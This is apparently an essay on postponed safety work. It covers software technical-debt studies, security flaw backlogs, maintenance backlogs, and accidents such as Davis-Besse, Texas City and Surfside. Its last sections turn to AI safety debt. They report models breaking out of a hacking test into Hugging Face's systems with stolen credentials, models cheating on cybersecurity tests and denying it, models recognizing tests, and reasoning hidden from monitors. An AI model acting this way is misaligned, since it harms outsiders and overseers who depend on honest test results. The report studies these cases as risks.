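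Sensible waiting looks much like procrastination to an outsider. *Incentives for procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) considers an employer who wants a worker to wait when a task is burdensome and do it when it is easier. If the employer doesn't know how the burden varies, there may be no incentive scheme that gets a procrastinator to do this perfectly. The best available scheme usually has penalties that increase the longer the worker delays.

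Records could help show whether managers are re-ranking safety tasks well or neglecting them. If they are re-ranking well, the riskiest tasks should get done even in busy months, and a postponed task should move down the list after someone learns more about its risk or cost. If they are neglecting the work, tasks would slip whenever a release approached, however dangerous the gap. A company could also give engineers a random sample of finished and dropped tasks, without saying which are which, and ask them to rate the risk each task addresses and its cost. If they rated the dropped tasks as addressing equally serious risks at no greater cost, the managers had not been choosing well.

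The butane at Lima looks like neglect, because the fix was cheap, valuable and well understood for eight years. The O-rings are harder to judge, since NASA's engineers repeatedly reviewed the damage and gave reasons for flying. A recorded reason doesn't prove good judgment, so somebody also has to check whether it rests on new tests or analysis, or only on the last flight's safe return.

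## How much postponed work in software is ever finished?

Programmers eventually remove most of the notes they leave in code about unfinished work, but often without doing the work. In one well-studied group of projects, about 60% of the notes had disappeared, but somebody had fixed the problem in fewer than half of those cases. Companies close half of their known security flaws within about eight months, but one in ten is still open after five years.

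### Following a comment through the code

When programmers take a shortcut, they often write a comment beside it that starts with "TODO" or "FIXME". Comments don't affect how the program runs, so they serve only as reminders. One in TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, contains a programmer's name and the words "insufficiently tested". Researchers call shortcuts acknowledged in this way self-admitted technical debt. Open-source projects keep every past version of their code, so researchers can find out who added or removed a comment and when. Few of the comments concern safety, but each marks a task that somebody knew about and put off, usually without setting a date.

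A survival curve shows the share of comments still in the code at each age. It is hard to draw because some comments are still there when the study ends, and nobody knows how long they will last. Suppose a project has ten comments. Programmers remove two after 30 days and one after 100 days. Three more are only 60 days old when the study ends, and the other four are also still there when it ends.

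The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each comment only for as long as the researcher could observe it. Eight of the ten comments survive day 30, and four of the five still under observation survive day 100, so the estimated share left after 100 days is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A researcher who looked only at the three removed comments would conclude that none lasts longer than 100 days. The half-life is the age at which the estimated share falls to 50%, and in this example it never falls that far.

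### Removed does not mean finished

*FIXME* (Muse, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the early research on code comments in which programmers admit to technical debt. In 2014, Potdar and Shihab reported that programmers on four large open-source projects had removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of these comments. They also found that the amount of admitted debt did not rise with time pressure and that experienced programmers had introduced most of it. Bavota and Russo later studied 159 projects and found that the comments lasted for more than 1,000 saved changes to the code on average. The number of comments kept growing because programmers added new ones that nobody dealt with.

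*An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017) tracked the comments in five projects and got a more encouraging result. Programmers had removed most of them, from 40.5% in one project to 90.6% in another, and the comments they removed were usually their own. The median time before removal ranged from 18 to 172 days across the projects. These medians probably cover only the comments that were removed, since in at least one project more than half were still there.

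Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, went back to the same five projects to see what had happened to the code. Of 3,727 comments left after they deleted duplicates, 2,243 (60%) had apparently been removed. They then checked the apparent removals of comments that belonged to a method, which is a named block of code that does one job. In about 15% of these, somebody had only moved or reworded the comment or renamed the file, which left 1,691 genuine removals.

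| What happened when the comment disappeared | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deleted the method, or the whole class (a group of methods) | 736 | 44% |
| The method stayed as it was | 176 | 10% |
| Somebody changed the method | 779 | 46% |

The share that vanished with deleted code varied from 26% in one project, Camel, to 60% in two others, Log4j and Tomcat.

A change to the method does not prove that the programmer fixed the problem. Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019), in *Wait For It*, therefore read a random sample of 335 removals from these projects. They set aside 49 in which the comment had not really gone or had never recorded any debt. The programmer had fixed the problem in 42% of the other 286. If either this breakdown or the earlier one holds for the whole collection, programmers had finished between a fifth and a quarter of all the work they noted down. Some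 comments still in the code may yet lead to a fix, so the final figure could be higher.

Deleting code is often a good way to end a debt. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) uses the label "Magic" for debts that disappear because a team rewrites, replaces or shuts down a system. When the debt is postponed safety work, deleting the feature for good also ends the exposure, but a new version of the feature may need the same safeguard, and the reminder to add it will be gone.

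The 176 comments that disappeared from unchanged code were removed for different reasons. One Tomcat programmer decided against a task, noting that the new function was possible but would make the code "messy". In another Tomcat case, somebody had apparently done the work earlier and left the comment in place. Readers can tell these cases apart only because the programmers explained them, and Zampetti and colleagues found an explanation or acknowledgement for only about 8% of all removals.

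### Tests and vulnerabilities wait longest

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types*, sorted about 17,000 comments from seven deep-learning frameworks, which are software for building neural networks. They left out comments less than a year old because programmers had had little time to deal with them. On average, programmers had removed 65% of the rest, with rates ranging from 38% in Caffe to 90% in Deeplearning4j. These figures include comments that disappeared because the files containing them were deleted.

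The average half-life was 102 days for comments about poor design, 293 days for missing or weak tests and 364 days for missing documentation. The average for tests is unreliable because it leaves out two frameworks in which the survival curve never fell to half and includes one, Keras, that had a single comment about tests. TensorFlow had nearly 300 comments about tests, and their half-life was 651 days, compared with 211 days for comments about design. In all five frameworks with a figure for both, the half-life was longer for tests, though in some the gap was only a few days. This delay matters for safety work because an untested safeguard still counts as a debt under Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's definition.

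Comments reveal only the shortcuts that programmers admit to. For *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020), Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta used SonarQube, a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in code. It found 133,670 items in 31 open-source systems and two companies' systems. In the open-source systems, 92% of bugs were still there after 100 days, along with 94% of "code smells" (code that is confusing or hard to maintain) and 99% of vulnerabilities. At one company, the figures were 18%, 14% and 23%, with vulnerabilities again lasting longest.

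Zabardast and colleagues conclude that companies clear these items faster than open-source projects do, but the conclusion rests on one of the two companies studied, where the team made a point of writing clean code. At the other company, nearly every item was still there after 100 days. Its developers said they used the scanner to keep out new problems and did not go back to fix old ones. Many of the items may not be worth fixing. In earlier research by Marcilio and colleagues, developers fixed fewer than 9% of the issues the same scanner reported.

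### Does it matter who took the shortcut?

The evidence is mixed on whether a task that depends on one person's memory fares worse after that person leaves. In *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?* (2021), debts lasted for similar lengths of time whether the original programmer or a colleague repaid them. *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt and Its Impact on Time-to-Fix* (2026) reports a large difference for one kind of structural problem, code that breaks the intended separation between parts of a program. The original programmers made more than 80% of their repairs within about 600 to 800 days, while other people took 2,000 to 3,000 days to reach the same share.

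That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of having the original programmer do the work. People change jobs, so someone else will nearly always make a repair that comes after seven years, however good the original programmer was at clearing debts. A fairer comparison would measure, from the day a programmer leaves a project, whether that person's open tasks close more slowly than similar tasks whose owners stayed.

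### Tickets and action items

Teams also record postponed work as tickets in an issue tracker, where it is easier to see and assign than in a comment. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020) covers two of the projects in Maldonado's data, Hadoop and Camel. Developers resolved 71.7% of the debts described in tickets. The median repair took 25 hours, but a few took so long that the average was 872 hours, or more than five weeks. Much of this debt was hardly postponed, since developers resolved two-thirds of it within 100 hours.

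Many software companies also write a review after an outage that lists action items to prevent another. These items usually go into the same tracker as other work, so the 71.7% is a rough guide to how many get done. The true share could be higher, because outages get managers' attention. It could also be lower, because engineers often finish the quick repairs before anyone writes the review, leaving mostly slower work that has to compete with new features.

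### Security debt

Veracode, a company that scans other companies' software for security flaws, reports much larger figures. Its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) covers 1.6 million applications. It found that 82% of organizations had security debt, meaning flaws more than a year old, up from 74% the year before. The share with critical debt, meaning old flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit, rose from 50% to 60%.

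A single old flaw is enough to put an organization in these percentages, so they sound worse than they are. Among individual applications, 49% had security debt, up from 42%. If each application independently had a 49% chance of having debt, an organization with only three applications would have an 87% chance of having some. Veracode also says organizations are finding more flaws as they test more of their software, which would raise the figures even if the software were no worse.

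The half-life of a flaw, the time it took to close half of them, was 243 days, down slightly from 252 the previous year. The share of flaws still open falls much more slowly than it would if teams closed them at a constant rate, with half of the remaining flaws closed every further 243 days.

| Age of flaw | Still open at a constant rate | Actually still open | Share of open flaws closed per year |
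|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 42% | 58% in the first year |
| 2 years | 12.5% | 28% | 33% in the second year |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 10% | 29% a year from the third to the fifth |

The longer a flaw stays open, the less likely it is to close. A new flaw has a 58% chance of closing within a year, but one that has been open for a year has only a 33% chance of closing in the next. After five years, about 18 times as many flaws are still open as there would be if the first-year rate had continued.

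Veracode's curve could flatten even if flaws don't get harder to fix as they age, because the easy ones close first and leave mostly hard ones. Suppose that 45% of flaws are easy, with a constant half-life of 90 days, and the other 55% are hard, with a constant half-life of two years. This invented mixture leaves 51% open after 243 days, 42% after one year, 28% after two and 10% after five, which almost exactly matches Veracode's curve. To find out whether age itself matters, a researcher would have to compare flaws of the same type and severity within the same team.

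A team should fix flaws sooner if they become harder to fix as people forget the code. But if some were hard to fix from the start, reminders will not help much, and the team needs to set aside more time for them. Flaws in third-party code are an example of this second kind. They have a half-life of 358 days, partly because updating one third-party component can break another that depends on it. They make up 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical security debt.

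Veracode sells scanning tools and an automated service for fixing flaws, so it benefits when customers worry about their backlogs. But the open-source results of Zabardast and colleagues, who used a different company's scanner, suggest that Veracode has not exaggerated how long flaws last. They found 99% of vulnerabilities still open after 100 days, whereas Veracode's 243-day half-life implies about 75%. However, volunteers' projects differ from those of paying customers, and the comparison doesn't show whether security debt really rose in the past year.

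The company also had to correct its data for false repairs. Some developers had scanned the wrong files, and when they later scanned the right ones, the system marked every flaw it no longer found as "fixed". The analysts excluded the largest 0.01% of these events, which accounted for more than one in ten closed findings and would have overstated how much work the teams had done.

### AI coding tools could move the backlog either way

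AI tools introduce new flaws by writing code quickly, but they can also repair old ones. If flaws arrive and are repaired at steady rates, the number open equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. A team whose AI tools double the arrival rate must halve the average time a flaw stays open to keep its backlog from growing. The half-life of flaws in Veracode's data fell by only 4% in a year.

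Veracode suspects that AI-written code contributed to a rise in high-risk flaws, from 8.3% to 11.3% of the total, but it did not measure how much of the code came from AI. It cites its own 2025 test, in which AI-generated code failed 86% of the checks for cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser), though newer models may do better.

*TODO* (2026) examines 81 comments in which programmers admit a debt and mention AI. In 34 of them, the programmer had doubts about AI-written code or had put off checking it, as in "AI Generated, please check the fields." These programmers had most often postponed testing. In another 22 comments, programmers blamed AI for the problem, and in 19 they mentioned it as a way to solve one. The sample is small and excludes programmers who used AI without saying so. It does show a new way to take on safety debt, in which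 a programmer accepts AI-written code in seconds and postpones the slower work of checking it.

### Three measures from a team's own tracker

A team's issue tracker already contains most of the information the team needs to find out whether its postponed safety work is getting done.

The age of open tasks is the easiest thing to measure. The team can count the safety tasks that have been open for more than three months, one year and two years, and look at the oldest ones individually. The average time to close a task is no substitute, because it leaves out tasks that are still open. Age should be measured from the day somebody first accepted the task. Otherwise, a developer can make a three-year-old task look new by closing it and opening a copy.

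A team can tell whether a task's due date is reliable by counting how often somebody has moved it and noting whether new information was the reason. One delay while engineers test a better sensor is no cause for concern, but five one-month delays with no new information look like procrastination. The tracker has to keep the old dates, and the team should count tasks without a date separately.

To measure the share of safety tasks closed without a fix, the team has to read a random sample of closed tasks, because status labels can be wrong, as the flaws falsely labeled "fixed" in Veracode's data show. The team checks whether each task has a tested fix, another measure that does the same job, or a decision by a named person to drop it. The rest were closed for no recorded reason, perhaps because somebody deleted the code or cleared out the tracker. A high share closed without a fix is acceptable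 if most of those tasks were obsolete and somebody wrote that down.

Teams should report the three figures together, because it is easy to improve one while making another worse. Closing every task more than a year old makes the backlog look young but raises the share closed without a fix. Deleting the due dates reduces the count of postponements to zero while the tasks keep getting older.

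## What happens when safety maintenance is put off in physical industries?

Oil platforms, hospitals and government buildings all have large backlogs of overdue maintenance, and most of those backlogs are growing. In the latest figures from Norway and England, the backlog of work that is most dangerous to postpone grew more slowly than the rest or shrank, which suggests that managers protect this work to some extent. Accidents at a nuclear reactor, an oil refinery and an apartment building show how postponed work can contribute to a disaster, usually together with bad design or operation.

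| | Whole backlog | Most dangerous part |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's fixed offshore facilities, 2025 | Overdue preventive work nearly doubled in a year | Fell somewhat |
| Health service buildings in England, 2025/26 | £17.35 billion, up 9.1% in a year | £3.71 billion, up 5.8% |
| US federal buildings, 2024 | $370 billion, up from $170 billion in 2017 | No separate figure |

### What the backlogs contain

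Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, collects maintenance figures from every oil and gas facility for its yearly risk report, RNNP. Preventive maintenance, which crews do at set intervals to stop equipment from failing, joins the backlog when its due date passes. For corrective maintenance, which repairs known faults, Havtil counts all the work identified but not done, and separately counts the part that is past its deadline. It calls a fault critical if the loss of function would affect health, safety or the environment.

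Havtil (2026) found that the preventive maintenance backlog in 2025 was the largest since 2015. It had grown at 40 of the 77 facilities that reported hours, and at two of them by more than 11,000 hours. The increase started from a low base, since Havtil had described the total a year earlier as only a few hours. Critical preventive work and overdue critical repairs both fell in 2025, although several facilities still missed their own deadlines for critical work. A working group cited in *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel*, a Norwegian government paper (Regjeringen), also found that operators keep up with critical repairs while the rest of the backlog grows.

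The figures for critical backlog depend on how well operators classify their equipment. A broken valve that nobody has classified as critical cannot appear in them. Havtil found that some facilities had not classified all their equipment, and that the share classified as critical varied widely between facilities even though operators use nearly the same method. The regulator's audits of some operators also found more unfinished work on surfaces, insulation and fire-resistant coatings than the reported figures show.

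In 2025, crews spent 10% more hours on preventive maintenance than the year before, but 28% more on modifications and projects. Hours worked during planned shutdowns, when crews can do jobs that require production to stop, fell by nearly 45%. That drop may explain part of the new backlog, though Havtil does not make the connection.

England's National Health Service (NHS) measures its maintenance backlog as the cost of bringing buildings back to a defined condition, according to *Cost to clear NHS backlog maintenance rises to over £17.3 billion* (2026) from BCIS, a company that sells building cost data. The figure includes only work that should already have been done. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, describes high-risk repairs as those needed urgently to prevent catastrophic failure, major disruption to clinical services or safety deficiencies. The category therefore covers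 more than safety, because an urgent repair that only kept a clinic open could also qualify.

The high-risk part of the backlog grew by 5.8% in 2025/26. It had grown by 27% the year before, according to NHS Providers' *We can’t keep wasting money 'propping up' unfit buildings* (2025). Growth slowed as hospitals and other NHS bodies raised spending on the whole backlog by 62%, to £1.65 billion. If every pound spent had removed a pound of backlog, the total would have fallen from £15.91 billion to £14.26 billion. It rose to £17.35 billion, so new deterioration, newly discovered work and higher prices must have added about £3.1 billion, nearly twice what the NHS spent.

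US federal accounting rules define deferred maintenance as work that an agency did not do when it should have, or when it was scheduled, and put off to a later period. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that the estimated cost of deferred maintenance for federal buildings more than doubled between 2017 and 2024. This total includes both worn carpets and broken fire alarms, so it does not show whether the danger has doubled too.

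Much of the backlog belongs to the Department of Defense. GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026) puts the department's share at $285 billion in 2025, about 11% of the value of its 736,000 facilities, up from $137 billion in 2020. The department uses a model to calculate recommended upkeep spending and aims to fund at least 90% of that amount, but the armed services have generally requested about 80%. GAO also found that the department had not fully determined what risks this shortfall creates, and that its repair records were too unreliable to show how many jobs it finished on time.

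The size of a backlog can depend on who estimates it. In December 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages offices for other federal agencies, estimated that deferred work on its properties would cost about $26 billion. Three months later, *The Cost of Inaction* (2026), a report by the Public Buildings Reform Board (PBRB), which Congress set up to find surplus federal property, put the cost at $50 billion.

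GSA cannot clear its postponed repairs simply by choosing to spend more. Its tenants pay rent into a fund for the buildings, but Congress decides how much of the fund GSA may use. In *Federal Real Property*, Marroni (2026) testified for GAO that Congress had not let GSA spend about $14.9 billion it requested between 2011 and 2025. Thirteen major repair projects that GSA had to submit again for 2024 would cost a combined $300 million more than when it first proposed them. The increase is like interest on a debt, although part of it probably reflects a general rise in construction prices.

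### Davis-Besse, 2002

A subsidiary of FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio at the time. The water that cools the plant's reactor contains boric acid. The control rods pass through metal nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, and if a nozzle cracks, the water leaks out and leaves acid that can eat into the lid.

In 1990, engineers proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the lid so that staff could inspect and clean the lid properly. The company kept putting this off and had still not done it in 2002. During refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, staff found acid deposits on the lid, but they restarted the reactor without removing all of them. From 1999, rust particles in the air of the reactor building clogged filters so quickly that staff had to keep replacing them, but nobody traced the rust to the lid.

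Early in 2001, the operator of another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. In August, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, in the spring of 2002, and argued that earlier inspections had found no sign of leaking nozzles. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but in December the agency accepted a compromise that let the reactor run until February 16, 2002, with precautions such as a lower operating temperature.

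After the shutdown, workers found that the acid had eaten through roughly six inches of steel in the lid, leaving a cavity about the size of a football. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the reactor's pressure. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC later estimated that the reactor had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery.

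The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the compromise. The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed this. The 47 extra days probably caused little of the damage. If the acid had eaten the steel at a steady rate since 1996, they would account for about 2% of the cavity. They mattered because they prolonged the risk when the lid was already close to failure. Most of the damage came from years of incomplete cleaning, which kept staff from seeing the leak. The original causes were a nozzle alloy that tends to crack and a structure that made inspection difficult.

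A smaller accident shows the same problem with postponed inspections. The Fuels Industry Association of South Africa describes a pipeline that corroded and ruptured after staff failed to complete a scheduled inspection. Managers had put off replacing the pipe to save money. They treated the job as routine because, without the inspection, nobody knew that the metal had become thin enough to make it urgent.

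### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an old drum and shot out of its stack, which was open to the air. The vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board traced the drum's history in its 2007 final report. A safer design would have sent the vapor to a flare, which burns it off at a distance. The refinery's previous owner, Amoco, considered removing such open stacks in 1991 and 1993 but funded neither plan. In 1997 it replaced the worn drum and stack with the same kind of equipment. BP took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998, and soon asked its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but managers chose a cheaper option.

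Some much smaller repairs had not been done either. Workers had reported faults in the tower's level gauge, in the sight glass that let them check the level by eye, and in a pressure valve, but supervisors started the unit without having them repaired. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid and falling, when the tower held about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound.

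Postponement explains the open stack and much of the misleading information in the control room. But operators also pumped liquid in for hours without letting any out, contrary to the startup procedure. Some of them had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. BP had placed temporary office trailers close to the drum, and everyone who died was in or near them. Moving the trailers would have saved most or all of those lives, even with the same drum and broken gauge.

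Investigators found eight serious incidents involving the drum between 1994 and 2004. None were fatal, so the record would have looked reassuring to anyone who counted only deaths. As with the shuttle's damaged seals, people could take these incidents as warnings or as evidence that the equipment could withstand such problems.

### Champlain Towers South, 2021

Champlain Towers South was a 12-storey apartment building in Surfside, Florida, completed in 1981. In October 2018, an engineer hired by the owners' association reported major structural damage to the concrete below the pool deck. The waterproofing had failed, and the deck was flat, so water did not drain off. He estimated repairs to the building would cost about $9 million. The next month, a town building official told residents the building was in very good shape.

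The owners would have to pay for the repairs themselves, and they argued over the cost and scope. Several board members resigned in 2019. In April 2021, the board's president wrote to the owners that the concrete had become much worse and that the planned work would now cost about $15 million. This figure included other improvements, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the delay. The first payments were due on July 1. On June 24, part of the building collapsed during the night and killed 98 people.

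The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that investigates building failures, released preliminary findings in 2023 and 2024. Its investigators thought the collapse probably began in the pool deck, which fell several minutes before the tower. The original design was much too weak, and in some places the connections between the deck and its columns had only about half the strength the building code required. Builders also placed some steel reinforcement incorrectly. Later work added heavy planters, sand and paving, and corrosion weakened the deck further.

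The delay left people living beside a deck that had been unsafe since 1981. The 2018 repair plan aimed to fix damaged concrete and waterproofing, but nobody had yet identified the full weakness of the design. Prompt repairs might still have prevented the collapse, because crews would have had to remove the deck's planters and paving and might have noticed that it was too weak. The crews might also have restored the surface without strengthening the deck. Under the narrow definition of safety debt, the repairs the owners knew about were debt, while the design error was an undiscovered hazard. Florida later required many owners' associations to save for structural repairs.

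### Do larger backlogs lead to more accidents?

Like the accidents that Rasmussen studied, these three cases can't show how often postponed work ends in disaster. If 90% of refineries had overdue safety work and the delays had no effect on accidents, investigators would still find overdue work at about 90% of the refineries that exploded. To learn whether backlogs make accidents more likely, researchers have to compare sites with large and small backlogs, including sites that had no accidents.

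In 2024, the regulator Havtil compared unfinished repairs with reported incidents. Skogen's presentation of the results, *Hva sier RNNP-dataene om vedlikehold?*, reports that the number of incidents on fixed offshore facilities moved together with the trend in unfinished repairs. At onshore plants, the number of incidents moved together with the amount of unfinished repairs. Workers' views of maintenance also varied with the amount of unfinished work, both offshore and onshore.

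The presentation gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether halving a backlog would prevent a tenth of incidents or hardly any. Older and larger plants may have more unfinished repairs and more incidents without one causing the other. Incidents could also add to the backlog by damaging equipment. A stronger study would measure each site's backlog at the start of a year, count incidents during that year, and compare sites of similar age, size and activity.

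National totals also leave it unclear whether postponing maintenance leads to more accidents. Norway's preventive maintenance backlog nearly doubled in 2025, but the number of near misses that could have become major accidents stayed at 32. There were five significant gas or oil leaks in each year, and no deaths. One reason may be that operators kept up with the critical work. But real changes are also hard to detect in counts this small. If the average is 32 a year, chance alone will often move the count by five or six, so a 10% increase in danger would not be detectable in one year's figures.

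The English figures suggest the opposite. BCIS reports that building and infrastructure failures caused 6,697 clinical service incidents in 2025/26, up 63% from 4,100 the year before. The backlog grew by 9% in the same year. Two yearly totals can't show that the backlog caused the increase, and hospitals may have become better at reporting incidents.

The cases provide another kind of evidence because they show how a delay caused harm. Acid on the lid at Davis-Besse ate through the steel, and establishing that requires no comparison with other reactors. Other plants found cracked nozzles after the NRC's request and repaired them, and none had a comparable cavity. The cases are therefore good evidence that postponing maintenance can remove a safety margin without anyone noticing.

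Norway also tracks how often safeguards fail when crews test them. In 2025, fire detectors failed 0.2% of tests, below the industry's limit of 1%. Emergency shutdown valves on the pipes that connect platforms to the seabed failed 1.6%, above their limit of 1%. Operators get thousands of these results a year, so they can see a safeguard becoming less reliable long before there are enough accidents to show it.

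### What carries over to software and AI

In both software and buildings, postponed work tends to get more expensive and its risk is easy to miss. A software team that has not classified its safety tasks can report a small backlog of critical work, as can the operator of an oil platform with unclassified valves. A postponed test is especially hard to prioritize, because its result would have shown how urgent the repair was.

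Physical wear makes some of this easier to manage, because an inspector can measure how thin a pipe has become, estimate when it will fail and schedule its replacement. An untested software safeguard does not deteriorate in storage. Exposure grows with use, as in the drone example, and when attackers learn new methods or developers connect the product to other systems. A calendar date is therefore a poor guide to when the safeguard becomes urgent, so a team may do better to tie the work to changes in use.

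Engineers also know how to replace a valve, repair concrete or add a flare, and can estimate the cost. Airlines are allowed to fly with certain broken parts for a limited time because engineers have worked out in advance how the aircraft will perform without them. Some software repairs, such as updating a component with a known flaw, are just as familiar. But other safeguards for AI systems, such as the drone team's collision avoidance, still need research, so more money and a firm date may not be enough to finish them.

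## Why is safety debt harder to repay at AI companies?

An AI company can fall behind on safety without postponing anything, because a test that one model passed may reveal little about the next model. Even when the company knows about a gap, researchers may not know how to close it. The position paper *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) gives these as two of four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. The other two are that most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and that attackers or the AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps.

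Wallich and Douglas define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs. A gap opens when a company's evidence no longer supports one of its safety claims. For example, a company may claim that its model refuses to help users break into computer networks. If the company tested only an earlier version, it needs new evidence, and perhaps a new safeguard, before it can make that claim about the current version.

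This definition is broader than Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's because it includes debt that grows without anyone making a decision. Once someone writes the gap down, closing it becomes an obligation that the company can meet, postpone or drop, so the gap can also become debt in the narrower sense.

### When a passed test stops counting

In Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, says of an AI model that "you're sort of growing it." Developers do not write a model's behavior line by line, so they learn how it behaves largely by giving it tasks and watching, and much of the evidence for their safety claims comes from tests.

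Suppose a chatbot refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). The company can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, or roughly three divided by the number of tests. With a million harmful requests a year, there could still be up to 3,000 failures. The estimate also holds only for requests like those in the test.

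A new version of a model is often used in ways the previous one was not. A test with one-page inputs does not show what the model will do with a 500-page file that has a harmful instruction hidden on page 300. A model that could only suggest a destructive command can run it once it has access to a computer. A model that developers tested on programmers' questions may end up advising teenagers.

Each added tool, input length or group of users multiplies the number of combinations to test. With six tools that can each be on or off, three input lengths and four groups of users, there are 768 combinations. A seventh tool doubles that to 1,536. No company can test all of them thoroughly, so somebody has to judge which old results still apply. Developers may also not know about every use of their model. The review of AI debt by Tukur and colleagues includes "undeclared consumers", which are other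 programs that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge.

Safety evidence can also expire when a new model works differently inside. Companies look for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, September 2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that Astra, a new OpenAI model, would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If some of Astra's reasoning is never written out, OpenAI can't assume that a monitor that caught bad plans in older models will catch them in Astra.

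Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, as Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would get a perfect score, but that score would not be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Repairs that nobody knows how to make

Allman's conditions for taking on technical debt include knowing that a good solution exists. AI companies often can't meet that condition. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to.

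Outside reviewers agree that the problem is unsolved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, graded no company above C− for existential safety, the category where companies scored lowest. The reviewers also questioned two leading lines of research because "detection is not prevention": one tries to understand a model's inner workings, and the other tries to monitor its written reasoning.

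A due date means less when nobody knows how to make the repair. Suppose a company is trying three methods, each with an independent 20% chance of working within a year. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so even a diligent team would miss a one-year deadline about half the time. A fairer deadline would be for testing all three methods and reporting the results, with the company stating in advance what it will restrict if none of them works.

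Some repairs are well understood. Tukur and colleagues collected 34 guidelines for reducing AI debt, such as continuously monitoring a system for changes in its behavior, or designing it so that a person can take control. Of these, 26 concern security and only eight concern safety. Safety has fewer guidelines even relative to its number of problems, since the 31 types of debt in the review map to 12 security vulnerabilities and six safety hazards.

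The review is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how much debt companies carry, because it counts types of debt in published studies and does not measure how common each type is in practice. It also favored established journals and conferences, which would miss most of what AI companies do internally. Of the seven earlier works in its comparison table, only one deals specifically with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that one draws on experience rather than systematic data.

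### Harm to outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI gave two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, a hacking challenge as part of a safety test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models inferred that the answers might be at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke out of the test environment. They used stolen credentials and further security flaws to get into some of Hugging Face's live systems.

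Like the bystanders under the drones, Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run this test and could not have avoided the attack by choosing a safer product. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, writes that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) had also breached a second company. Gioino adds that Claude models made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests.

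These attacks also show that a model can put outsiders at risk before its public release. OpenAI had not yet released one of its two models to anyone. A company that postpones a safeguard until launch may expose outsiders to harm for months beforehand.

### Gaps that something is looking for

Attackers search for the weakest point in an AI model's safeguards and keep using it, whereas a cracked nozzle in a nuclear reactor leaks wherever it happens to be cracked. Closing most of the gaps therefore reduces the danger by much less than the proportion closed suggests. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in 999 of 1,000 possible situations. If requests were spread evenly, one in 1,000 would succeed, but an attacker who finds the unguarded situation can succeed every time. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that attackers have even more freedom with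 models that anyone can download and modify, because they can alter the model itself to get around its safeguards.

AI models can also find gaps while trying to complete a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios. The institute counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If runs were independent, a model with a 12.6% rate would have about a 93% chance of trying to cheat at least once in 20 runs. Many such attempts may be harmless, but the models often failed to admit them when questioned.

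A list of safety gaps would be useful to an attacker, and perhaps to a model that could read it. A company that keeps such a list has to restrict access to the details, so it can't simply publish the list to prove that it is working through its debt.

### The debt card

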